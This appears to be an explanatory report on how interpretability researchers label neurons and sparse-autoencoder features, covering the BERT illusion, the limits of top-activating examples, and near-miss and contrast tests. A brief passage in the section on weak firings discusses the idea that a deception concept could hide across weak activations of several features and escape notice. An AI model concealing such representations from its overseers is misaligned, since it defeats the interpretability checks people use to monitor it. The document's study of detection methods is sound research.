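# Near-miss and contrast stimuli as evidence for neuron and feature labels

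## What does a label claim about a neuron or feature?

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. They often give a part a label, which is a short phrase, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code", for what that part represents. Researchers use labels to look for worrying contents in a model, such as representations of deception, and to choose which part to alter when they want the model to behave differently. Both uses depend on the label being right, but there is no ground truth to check it against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing bad labels, gives this as the first obstacle. A label is therefore a hypothesis, and it is often unclear exactly what it claims about the part.

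### Neurons and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. Each number is an activation, and the component that computes it is a neuron. A neuron fires on an input when its activation is above some threshold, usually zero. Researchers can also take a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, which measures how far the layer's state points in one direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part that yields a single number for each input, whether it is a neuron, a channel in an image network or a direction.

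Some neurons have one clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short phrase covers all of these. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, are polysemantic, though the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning.

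The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that gives each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons. These directions interfere with one another, so when one concept is present, the directions for others also become slightly active. This interference matters little if each concept is rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together. In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, it stored only the two most important. It stored four when each property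 was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model can assign full probability to the correct token there, but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because it gives the lower loss.

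### What a sparse autoencoder does

If concepts lie along directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of one layer. It has two halves. The encoder takes the layer's list of activations *x* and computes a new, usually much longer list, one number for each entry in a dictionary:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

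Here *w*ᵢ is a set of learned weights and *c*ᵢ a learned constant. An entry in this dictionary is a feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its activation. (Elhage and colleagues use "feature" more loosely, for a property of the input.) The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and *b* is another constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, which leaves a sparse code in which only a handful of features fire on any given token. The encoder weights determine when a feature fires, and the decoder direction is what the feature then contributes to the layer.

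Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. Most of these features did not closely match a single neuron. For 82% of those sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

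Features tend to be easier to label than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that they score higher than directions from other methods on automated measures of interpretability. But Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a feature, unlike a neuron, is a learned approximation of the model and not one of its components. When a label doesn't fit a feature, the label may be wrong, or the autoencoder may have learned a poor feature.

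### How researchers arrive at a label

To label a unit, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the unit most strongly, and write down what those passages have in common. In two examples from Kim and colleagues, a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" suggests the label "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" suggests "typos". A typical dictionary holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features. People can read the examples for only a small fraction of them, so language models now write most labels from the same sort of evidence.

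Some researchers start from the concept instead of the unit. They compare units' activations on two bodies of text, say worked-out reasoning and ordinary web pages, and give the concept's name to the units whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, object that the two bodies of text also differ in vocabulary and style. A unit that detects the word "wait" could be mislabeled as a reasoning unit.

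Top-activating examples are a natural place to start, but they are selected for the unit's highest activations, so they include no passage on which the unit did not activate. Tian and colleagues point out that such examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do.

### Three claims in one phrase

A researcher who labels a feature "errors in code" may mean that it fires only on errors in code, that it fires whenever there is such an error, or that the model uses it to represent such errors. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) combine the first two claims into a strict reading, on which a unit fires on all and only the inputs that fit the label. They test the third claim separately.

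**The unit fires only on the concept.** A false alarm, where the unit fires without the concept, counts against this claim. Researchers can look for false alarms by sampling inputs that activate the unit, weakly as well as strongly, and checking each for the concept. They can also write inputs that resemble the concept but don't contain it. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function. The feature also fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not when they put "rihgt" into English prose, so it was not a general typo detector.

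**The unit fires whenever the concept is present.** A miss, where the concept is present but the unit does not fire, is evidence against this claim. Top-activating examples cannot reveal misses, because the unit fires on all of them. Finding a miss requires inputs that contain the concept, preferably in varied forms, and that were chosen without looking at the unit's activations. Bricken and colleagues looked for misses in a feature they labelled "Arabic script". In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired in exactly those places. Templeton and colleagues did not make this claim for their features. They found it hard to measure, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and they suspected that many features together represent errors in code.

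A label may claim that **the model uses the unit to represent the concept**. Test inputs can't establish this, however many there are, because they show only what makes the unit fire. Bricken and colleagues note that an autoencoder learns from activations alone and could in theory pick up structure in the training text that the network doesn't use in its computation. The relevant evidence comes from changing the unit's activation and observing the output. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

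Part of the difficulty is that "represent" has several meanings. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and find three senses. In the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information be useful to the system or in a form it could use. The strictest requires that the state affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues think each sense suits different research, and they do not rank them. But evidence that a unit fires on the right inputs shows representation only in the loosest sense, and a researcher who plans to edit or monitor a model usually needs more.

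Even an effect on the output doesn't fully establish what a feature does. Ma and colleagues observe that boosting a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change its style, even if the feature has nothing to do with reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that two neurons could both fit the label "numerical values" while one detects numbers and the other compares them.

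### Counting the errors

Counting is enough to check whether a unit fires only on the concept and whether it fires whenever the concept is present. In a hypothetical test of the label "errors in code", 100 of 1,000 code snippets contain an error.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | 60 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| **Concept absent** | 20 (false alarms) | 880 (correct silences) | 900 |
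| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires (60 out of 100, or 0.60), so misses lower it. Recall is the share of inputs on which the unit fires that fit the label (60 out of 80, or 0.75), so false alarms lower it. Both definitions follow Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire. Readers used to judging a detector, where the unit's firing would be the prediction, will expect the two terms to be swapped.

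Recall also depends on how common the concept is in the test. With 9,000 error-free snippets instead of 900, and the same rate of false alarms, there would be 200 false alarms and recall would drop to 60 out of 260, or 0.23, but precision would not change. The figures for the Arabic script feature are therefore impressive, because Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires.

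A label's score also depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Of the tokens where the Arabic feature was barely active, 25% were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those where its activation was above 5. Counting only strong activations would therefore raise the label's measured recall, but Arabic tokens that activated the feature weakly would no longer count as correct predictions.

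Someone must then decide which inputs fit the label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a text either expresses a concept or does not, and discards texts that its rating model rates as partly expressing it. Many labels are too vague to settle which inputs fit. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether a question mark counts. In the large set of machine-written labels they examined, more than 30% contained "related to". A label's wording can also change whether a response counts as a hit or a false alarm. Templeton and colleagues' feature also fires on a division by zero, which is a false alarm under the label "typos in code" and a hit under "errors in code".

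### Opposite names for the same error

Papers in this field give these errors conflicting names, mostly because they differ on whether the label predicts the unit's firing or the firing predicts whether the label fits. Huang and colleagues treat the label as the prediction. If it fits an input but the unit doesn't fire, they call that a Type I error, or false positive, because the label wrongly predicted firing. Ma and colleagues treat the unit's firing as the prediction, so their false positive is a text without reasoning that makes a supposed reasoning feature fire. The two papers therefore use equivalent terms for opposite errors. From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "miss" instead.

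| Paper | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Type I error | miss |
| Huang and colleagues | Type II error | false alarm |
| Ma and colleagues | false positive | false alarm |
| Ma and colleagues | false negative | miss, on a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning |
| Bricken and colleagues | specificity | when the unit fires, the concept is usually present (recall, as defined above) |
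| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | when the concept is present, the unit usually fires (precision, as defined above) |
| Tian and colleagues | sensitivity | how often the unit fires on new texts resembling its activating examples, with no label involved |
| Puri and colleagues | purity | how far strong activations are free of false alarms |

"Specificity" needs the most care because papers define it differently. In medical testing it is the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent for the invented snippets is the share of snippets not matching the label on which the unit stays silent, which would be 880 out of 900, or 0.98. In Bricken and colleagues' sense it is the share of firings that match the label, which is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Templeton and colleagues measure it by having a language model grade, from 0 to 3, how well the label matches the text on which a feature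 fires. Ma and colleagues' "reasoning specificity" requires both reliable firing on reasoning text and much weaker activation elsewhere, so a unit can fail it just by not firing on some reasoning text.

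## Why can the strongest-activating examples mislead?

Most labels start from a unit's top-activating examples. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages in a dataset, and a researcher reads the 20 with the strongest activations. All 20 concern bridges, so the researcher labels the feature "bridges". But only 300 of the 1,000 passages concern bridges, and passages about bridges become rarer as the activation falls.

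| Passages, by activation | Number | Fit the label | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Next 180 | 180 | 150 | 6 |
| Next 300 | 300 | 100 | 2 |
| Weakest 500 | 500 | 30 | 0.5 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 300 | 2.1 |

The label fits everything the researcher read, but its recall, the share of firings that fit it, is only 0.30. Of the 1,000 passages the feature fires on, 700 have nothing to do with bridges. Reading the top 200 would not help much, because 170 of them fit and the label would still look 85% right. A random sample of 20 from the 1,000 would make the problem obvious, because only about six would be about bridges.

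### What the top examples leave out

Real features often become less specific at weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest firings are nearly all on references to the bridge, but it also fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the firings, and the strong ones all rated highly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that by the same ratings the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge. The post likens the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". It also objects that the feature browser samples examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. Most firings are weak, so an upper interval may hold well under 1% of them and still take up as much of the page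 as the lowest one.

Sometimes the weaker firings fit a broader label than the strongest ones suggest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest firings concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. In other cases the weaker firings have a separate meaning. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in the image network ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. The top examples of a polysemantic unit come from whichever meaning produces the highest activations, so the other meanings may never appear among them.

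Bricken and colleagues looked for a neuron that matched their Arabic script feature by checking the top 20 examples of every neuron in the layer. Only one of those examples contained Arabic. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely fired on a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up a small fraction of its firings. Someone who read only the top examples would have concluded that no neuron in the layer had much to do with Arabic.

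Nor can the top examples reveal misses. In the invented case, the dataset might hold no further passages about bridges, or it might hold 2,700. The label's precision would be 1.00 in one case and 0.10 in the other, with the same top 20 in both. Tian and colleagues found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on an automated test, but which fired on none of the new texts that a language model wrote to resemble their activating examples. (For three of the eight, they suspect a flaw in how the new texts began.)

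The choice of dataset can also make a feature look dead, or narrower than it is. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations of autoencoders with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired. When they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never fired.

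Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how much of a neuron's range real words reach in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each of 924 neurons, they adjusted a numerical input step by step to push the activation as high as it would go. The average maximum was 42.5. The best single word in BERT's vocabulary reached 1.3 on average, about 3% of that. This shows that a neuron's highest activation in a dataset can be far below its maximum. The evidence is limited, however, because the optimised inputs lay far from any actual word and BERT would never receive them in use. The experiment also tested only single words, not whole sentences.

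In a narrow set of examples, a cue and a concept may always occur together. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If every top example contains "don't stop", a reader can't tell whether the feature needs that exact phrase, any negation before "stop", or just "stop". More examples of the same kind won't settle this, so the researcher needs near-misses, which are inputs meant to separate the possibilities.

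Finally, any ten passages could share many properties, such as topic, length, punctuation and grammar, so a reader looking for a pattern will often find one. A study of BERT, still the best-known warning about top examples, measured how often this happens.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, followed the usual method of looking at the sentences that most activated a neuron, in this case neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Any one of these datasets alone would have supported a confident label.

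To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. For randomly chosen neurons and random directions, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation in a dataset. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the set was a random draw.

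| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron's range | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction's range | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences had more in common than random ones, so the patterns annotators saw were at least partly real. But random directions did as well as neurons, even though there is no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture of neurons to represent a concept. Coherent top examples are therefore poor evidence that a unit is meaningful at all. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

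Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 activation values with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different region for each dataset, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be similar across datasets.

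That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. They attribute the patterns to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The few sentences at the far edge of a dataset in any direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions where annotators had found a pattern (0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the others (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so this may be only part of the explanation.

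The annotators are the remaining source. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also supplied 48% of all top activations, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But these outliers did not cause the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of sentences.

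Some of BERT's directions have a meaning that holds across all four datasets, but many more have one that holds only within a single dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's range into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the bands. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Top examples are a poor way to tell the two kinds of direction apart, because a sentence involves several concepts and the most noticeable one may not be the one the direction represents. The researchers advise checking every interpretation on several datasets.

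### Does the illusion affect later work?

The BERT study represented each sentence as a single vector, and it examined neurons and random directions that were not trained to be sparse. Some units studied later may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote one particular next token, because their function should be the same in any context. Each neuron's top prompts in that work also came from at least two parts of the Pile. The argument is reasonable, but two sources are not many, and the paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

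For sparse-autoencoder features, there is a more direct comparison with the random directions in BERT. Paulo and colleagues had a language model label features and then use each label to pick out the texts on which the feature fires, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The labels' median accuracy was 0.74 for trained features and 0.54 for features of an autoencoder with random weights. Trained features therefore did better than random ones, whereas neurons in the BERT study had looked no better than random directions. The two tests differ, however, because Paulo and colleagues tested whether a label predicts firing, while the BERT annotators only had to see a pattern.

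The dependence on datasets is harder to rule out. Paulo and colleagues got nearly the same median accuracy with the Pile (0.76) as with their main text collection (0.74). But a feature could get a good label from each collection and the two labels could still differ, as they did for neuron 221. To check for that, a researcher would have to test labels written from one collection on the other. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the related worry that automatic labels may hide how much a feature's firing depends on context.

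### Labels from the whole range

If the top examples are unrepresentative, labels could instead be written from a wider sample. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, wrote each label after reading 40 short passages. These were either the feature's strongest firings, a random sample of all its firings, or a fixed number from each band of its activation range. The model then used the label to judge 200 texts, once as whole texts and once by marked tokens within them. The feature fires on 100 of these texts, ten from each tenth of its range, and does not fire on the other 100. A third test used a small text-embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers for comparison, to measure how closely each text matched the label. All three scores are medians, and 0.5 is chance.

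| Examples behind the label | Whole texts | Marked tokens | Embedding match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random firings | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Firings from each band | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (another feature's label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The gain is small, and it reverses on the embedding test. Labels from the strongest firings were also better at ruling out texts where the feature did not fire but failed more often on weak firings, a trade-off that the medians don't show. All the labels did worse as firings weakened, and those from the strongest firings declined fastest. EleutherAI had found a similar pattern in July 2024 with features from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, where labels from the top examples were too narrow to cover the whole range. Paulo and colleagues note that a test restricted to strong firings would have missed the difference,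 and that such tests are common.

Two features show how either method can go wrong. For the first, the top examples gave a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range gave a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label was right for 93% of whole texts and the narrow one for 74%, which suggests that the feature responds to a string of letters more than to an idea. For the second feature, the top examples gave a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, with an accuracy of 89%. Examples from the whole range included weak activations that obscured this pattern, so they gave a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, with an accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing.

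The test probably favours wide labels. Nine-tenths of the firing texts come from below the top tenth of the range, so a narrow label can miss many of them. The silent texts are random, so even a label that is much too broad may fit few of them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random silent texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. If the silent texts were harder to tell apart from the firing ones, the small advantage of wide sampling might shrink or disappear.

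### Do weak firings matter?

A serious defence of relying on top examples is that weak activations may not deserve a label. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so it matters most to interpret those correctly. The larger effect is nearly a mathematical fact in the one-layer model they studied, where a feature adds to the score of each possible next token in proportion to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They admit that they have only informal arguments for larger models.

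On this view, a researcher should weight each firing by its activation instead of counting all firings equally. In the invented example, the strongest 20 firings contribute 200 units of activation and the weakest 500 contribute only 250. If fitting and non-fitting passages within a band have the same average activation, bridges make up 30% of the firings but 62% of the total activation (1,315 of 2,130 units). Bricken and colleagues plotted their Arabic feature this way and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic script.

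Weak firings may also be noise, such as interference between directions in superposition, which a label should not describe. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, they found a matching Arabic feature that was cleaner at low activations than the first model's, so at least part of the first feature's weak activity was an accident of training. EleutherAI found that weak firings were less related to a feature's apparent meaning in smaller dictionaries, as expected if a small dictionary forces unrelated material into the same feature.

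Oikarinen and Weng provide the strongest evidence against dismissing weak activations. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. They then calculated how much of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Images, by activation | Share of the neuron's effect | Share if all images mattered equally |
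|---|---|---|
| Strongest 15 | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Strongest 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Strongest 50% | 77% | 50% |

A top-15 image has nearly nine times the effect of an average one, so Bricken and colleagues are right that strong activations have larger effects. But strong activations are so rare that more than two-thirds of the total effect comes from outside the top tenth. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a label should cover the whole range of activations, and they propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet".

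Their result leaves the question open for sparse-autoencoder features. They studied ordinary neurons, and they added up the size of every change whether it helped or harmed the network. Noise that slightly spoils many predictions would therefore count as an effect, just as useful computation would. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) examined sparse-autoencoder features and found that high activation does not reliably indicate influence on the output. That weakens the assumption that strength equals importance, but the paper compares different features on the same input, while the dispute is about strong and weak activations of one feature.

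In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter says that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones. The commenter also suggests that a concept such as deception could be spread across weak activations of several features and affect the model when they occur together. A researcher who looked only at top examples would miss it. The post's author suggests counting a feature as active only above about half its maximum. This would make a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" accurate but leave most of the feature's activations unexplained.

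An experiment could distinguish between the two views. A researcher would remove a feature's weak firings only where the label does not fit. If the model's predictions get worse, by more than they do after a random change of the same size, the model was using those firings and the label is incomplete. If the predictions stay the same or improve, the firings were noise. Repeating the experiment on autoencoders trained from different random starts would also help, because noise should differ between them and a real second meaning should recur.

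It would also help to read the weak firings for a common pattern. If the examples share a topic or word form that the label omits, Kim and colleagues' diagnostic tool attributes the problem to the label writer, and a better label may fix it. If the examples have no coherent pattern, the tool attributes the problem to the autoencoder, since no wording would fit. The nuclear weapons feature looks like a case for a better label. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the answer may depend on how far down the activation range one reads. Other bridges and monuments form a recognisable group, but the median firing, going by the ratings, has no connection with the bridge.

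## What does a near-miss show that a random negative does not?

Examples from a unit's whole activation range show what makes it fire, but a label also implies that the unit doesn't fire on anything else. Researchers usually check this with random negatives, which are drawn at random from the texts on which the unit doesn't fire. A near-miss, which lacks the labelled concept but otherwise resembles texts that have it, is harder to find but more useful for choosing between labels. A test can distinguish two labels only if they predict different results, and nearly every label predicts that the unit won't fire on a random negative.

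The feature in EleutherAI's example fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, because the feature does not fire on "the bus will stop here". If only one in 500 passages where the feature does not fire contains "stop", a test with 100 random negatives has an 82% chance of including no such passage. The label would then be correct on every negative, and even if the test did include one such passage, the label would lose only one point.

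Huang and colleagues find the same weakness in a score based on ten texts, five from the top of a neuron's activation range and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron labeled "2000 and 2001" fires on "2000" but never on "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contain "2001", the five random texts expose the error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 5*p* when *p* is small. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", about one test in 200 would catch the error, even though the label is wrong about one of the two numbers it names.

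Real labels also do worse on harder negatives. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote labels and a second used them to predict which texts would make a feature fire. The score is the chance that the second model ranks a text on which the feature fires above one on which it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For randomly chosen features from eight models, average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 with random negatives, but only from 0.64 to 0.71 when the negatives were texts on which a similar feature fired. In one comparison, the harder negatives also removed an apparent difference between models. Labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83 and labels for GPT-2 scored 0.75 on random negatives, but both scored about 0.68 on the harder ones.

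### Where the idea comes from

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, introduced near-misses in 1970 in work on teaching concepts to a program. In a 2010 lecture, he explained them with an arch made of toy blocks, two posts with a third block on top. A single arch suggests which properties might matter, but not which are essential. The teacher then takes the top block off the posts and says this is not an arch. Only the support has changed, so the learner can conclude that the posts must support the top. Pushing the posts together until they touch also spoils the arch, so there must be a gap between them. Painting the top a different colour doesn't spoil the arch, so colour doesn't matter. The repainted arch is a varied positive, an input that has the concept but lacks one of its usual properties.

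*Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) points out that Winston's method required the teacher to know how the program represented an arch internally. Otherwise, an example that seemed to the teacher to differ from an arch in one respect might have differed in several respects in the program's representation. This problem is worse for interpretability researchers, because the model's internal representation is what they are trying to find out.

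Linguists use a similar method. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and have different meanings, which shows that English treats the two vowels as distinct sounds. *BLiMP* (2019) extends such minimal pairs to whole sentences to test language models on grammar. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set isolates one contrast between an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to tests of language processing more broadly. Ordinary test sets often have the same gaps as the training data. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It almost never did when the pair contained "sleeping", "tv" or "cat", so a model could score well just by noticing those words. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits that changed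 the right answer, such as changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a caption for a picture of two dogs. They did this for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items.

If a feature fires on a near-miss, the mistake is in its label, because the feature has no right answer to be judged against. This differs from testing a model on a contrast set, where each example has a right answer and the model is mistaken if it gets one wrong.

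### Four labels for one feature

The illustrative table below shows what four possible labels for the "stop" feature predict about six inputs. The four labels form six pairs, and the last column counts how many of those pairs each input separates.

| Input | "Stop" after "don't" | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "Stop" anywhere | Not stopping, in any words | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
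| "don't stop" | fires | fires | fires | fires | 0 |
| "won't stop" | silent | fires | fires | fires | 3 |
| "can't stop" | silent | silent | fires | fires | 4 |
| "stop" alone | silent | silent | fires | silent | 3 |
| "don't halt" | silent | silent | silent | fires | 3 |
| "don't go" | silent | silent | silent | silent | 0 |

"Don't stop" doesn't distinguish between any of these four labels. "Don't go" is no more useful for testing them than a random passage about tax law, even though it looks like a good near-miss. It would become useful if someone proposed a fifth label, "any verb after 'don't' or 'won't'", which predicts firing on "Don't go". How informative a near-miss is therefore depends on which rival labels the researcher is considering.

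No two of these inputs can separate all four labels, but "won't stop", "stop" alone and "don't halt" together can. The feature fires on "won't stop" but not on the other two, and only the second label predicts that. A researcher would still need to test "can't stop" to learn whether the feature responds to "stop" after any negation.

The same input can be a near-miss for one label and a positive for another. "Stop" alone is a near-miss for the second label, and the feature does not fire on it, which supports that label. The same input fits the label "'stop' anywhere", so the feature's failure to fire is a miss and shows that this label is too broad. The feature does fire on "won't stop", a near-miss for the first label. This is a false alarm and shows that the first label is too narrow.

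A label that passes such a test has only outperformed the rival labels it was tested against. Gardner and colleagues describe the same limit for contrast sets, which can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place but can't confirm that it is in the right one, because nobody can check every input near it.

### Separating a concept from its cue

Many disputes about labels are about whether a unit responds to a concept or to a cue that usually accompanies it. Suppose the label is "carrying on without stopping" and the suspected cue is the words "don't stop". The concept and the cue can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of input. The activation values here are invented.

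| | Words "don't stop" present | Words "don't stop" absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | "Don't stop singing" (8) | "Keep singing" (1) |
| **Concept absent** | "Don't stop signs have eight sides?" (7) | "The shop opens at nine" (0) |

The question about stop signs is a near-miss, and "Keep singing" is a varied positive. Including them shows that the activation depends mostly on the cue. Adding the cue raises it by 7 with or without the concept (from 1 to 8, and from 0 to 7), while adding the concept raises it by 1 with or without the cue (from 7 to 8, and from 0 to 1). A standard test compares only "Don't stop singing" with "The shop opens at nine" and finds a difference of 8, which looks like strong support for the label. This comparison always gives the sum of the two average effects, so it cannot show how much is due to each.

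Averages can also mislead. If the activations were 8 for "Don't stop singing" and 0 in the other three cells, the concept and the cue would each have an average effect of 4, although neither has any effect without the other. The researcher should therefore look at all four cells.

Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning features on inputs that had the cue without the concept and on inputs that had the concept without the cue. For the first kind, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, though that count includes small increases. For the second kind, they had a language model paraphrase reasoning passages in different words. They ran this second test only on features that had not responded to the inserted words, so the results show that the other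 features respond to the cue but don't rule out that they also respond to reasoning.

### Where the test inputs come from

Writing inputs by hand gives a researcher the most control. Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 items take about a person-week, though this varied greatly between datasets. They advise against watching a model's output while editing, because the items then become biased towards that model's quirks. The same advice makes sense for features, since a writer who can see the activations may keep editing until the label passes. However, writing by hand is too slow for a dictionary of millions of features, and a writer will test only the rival labels they think of.

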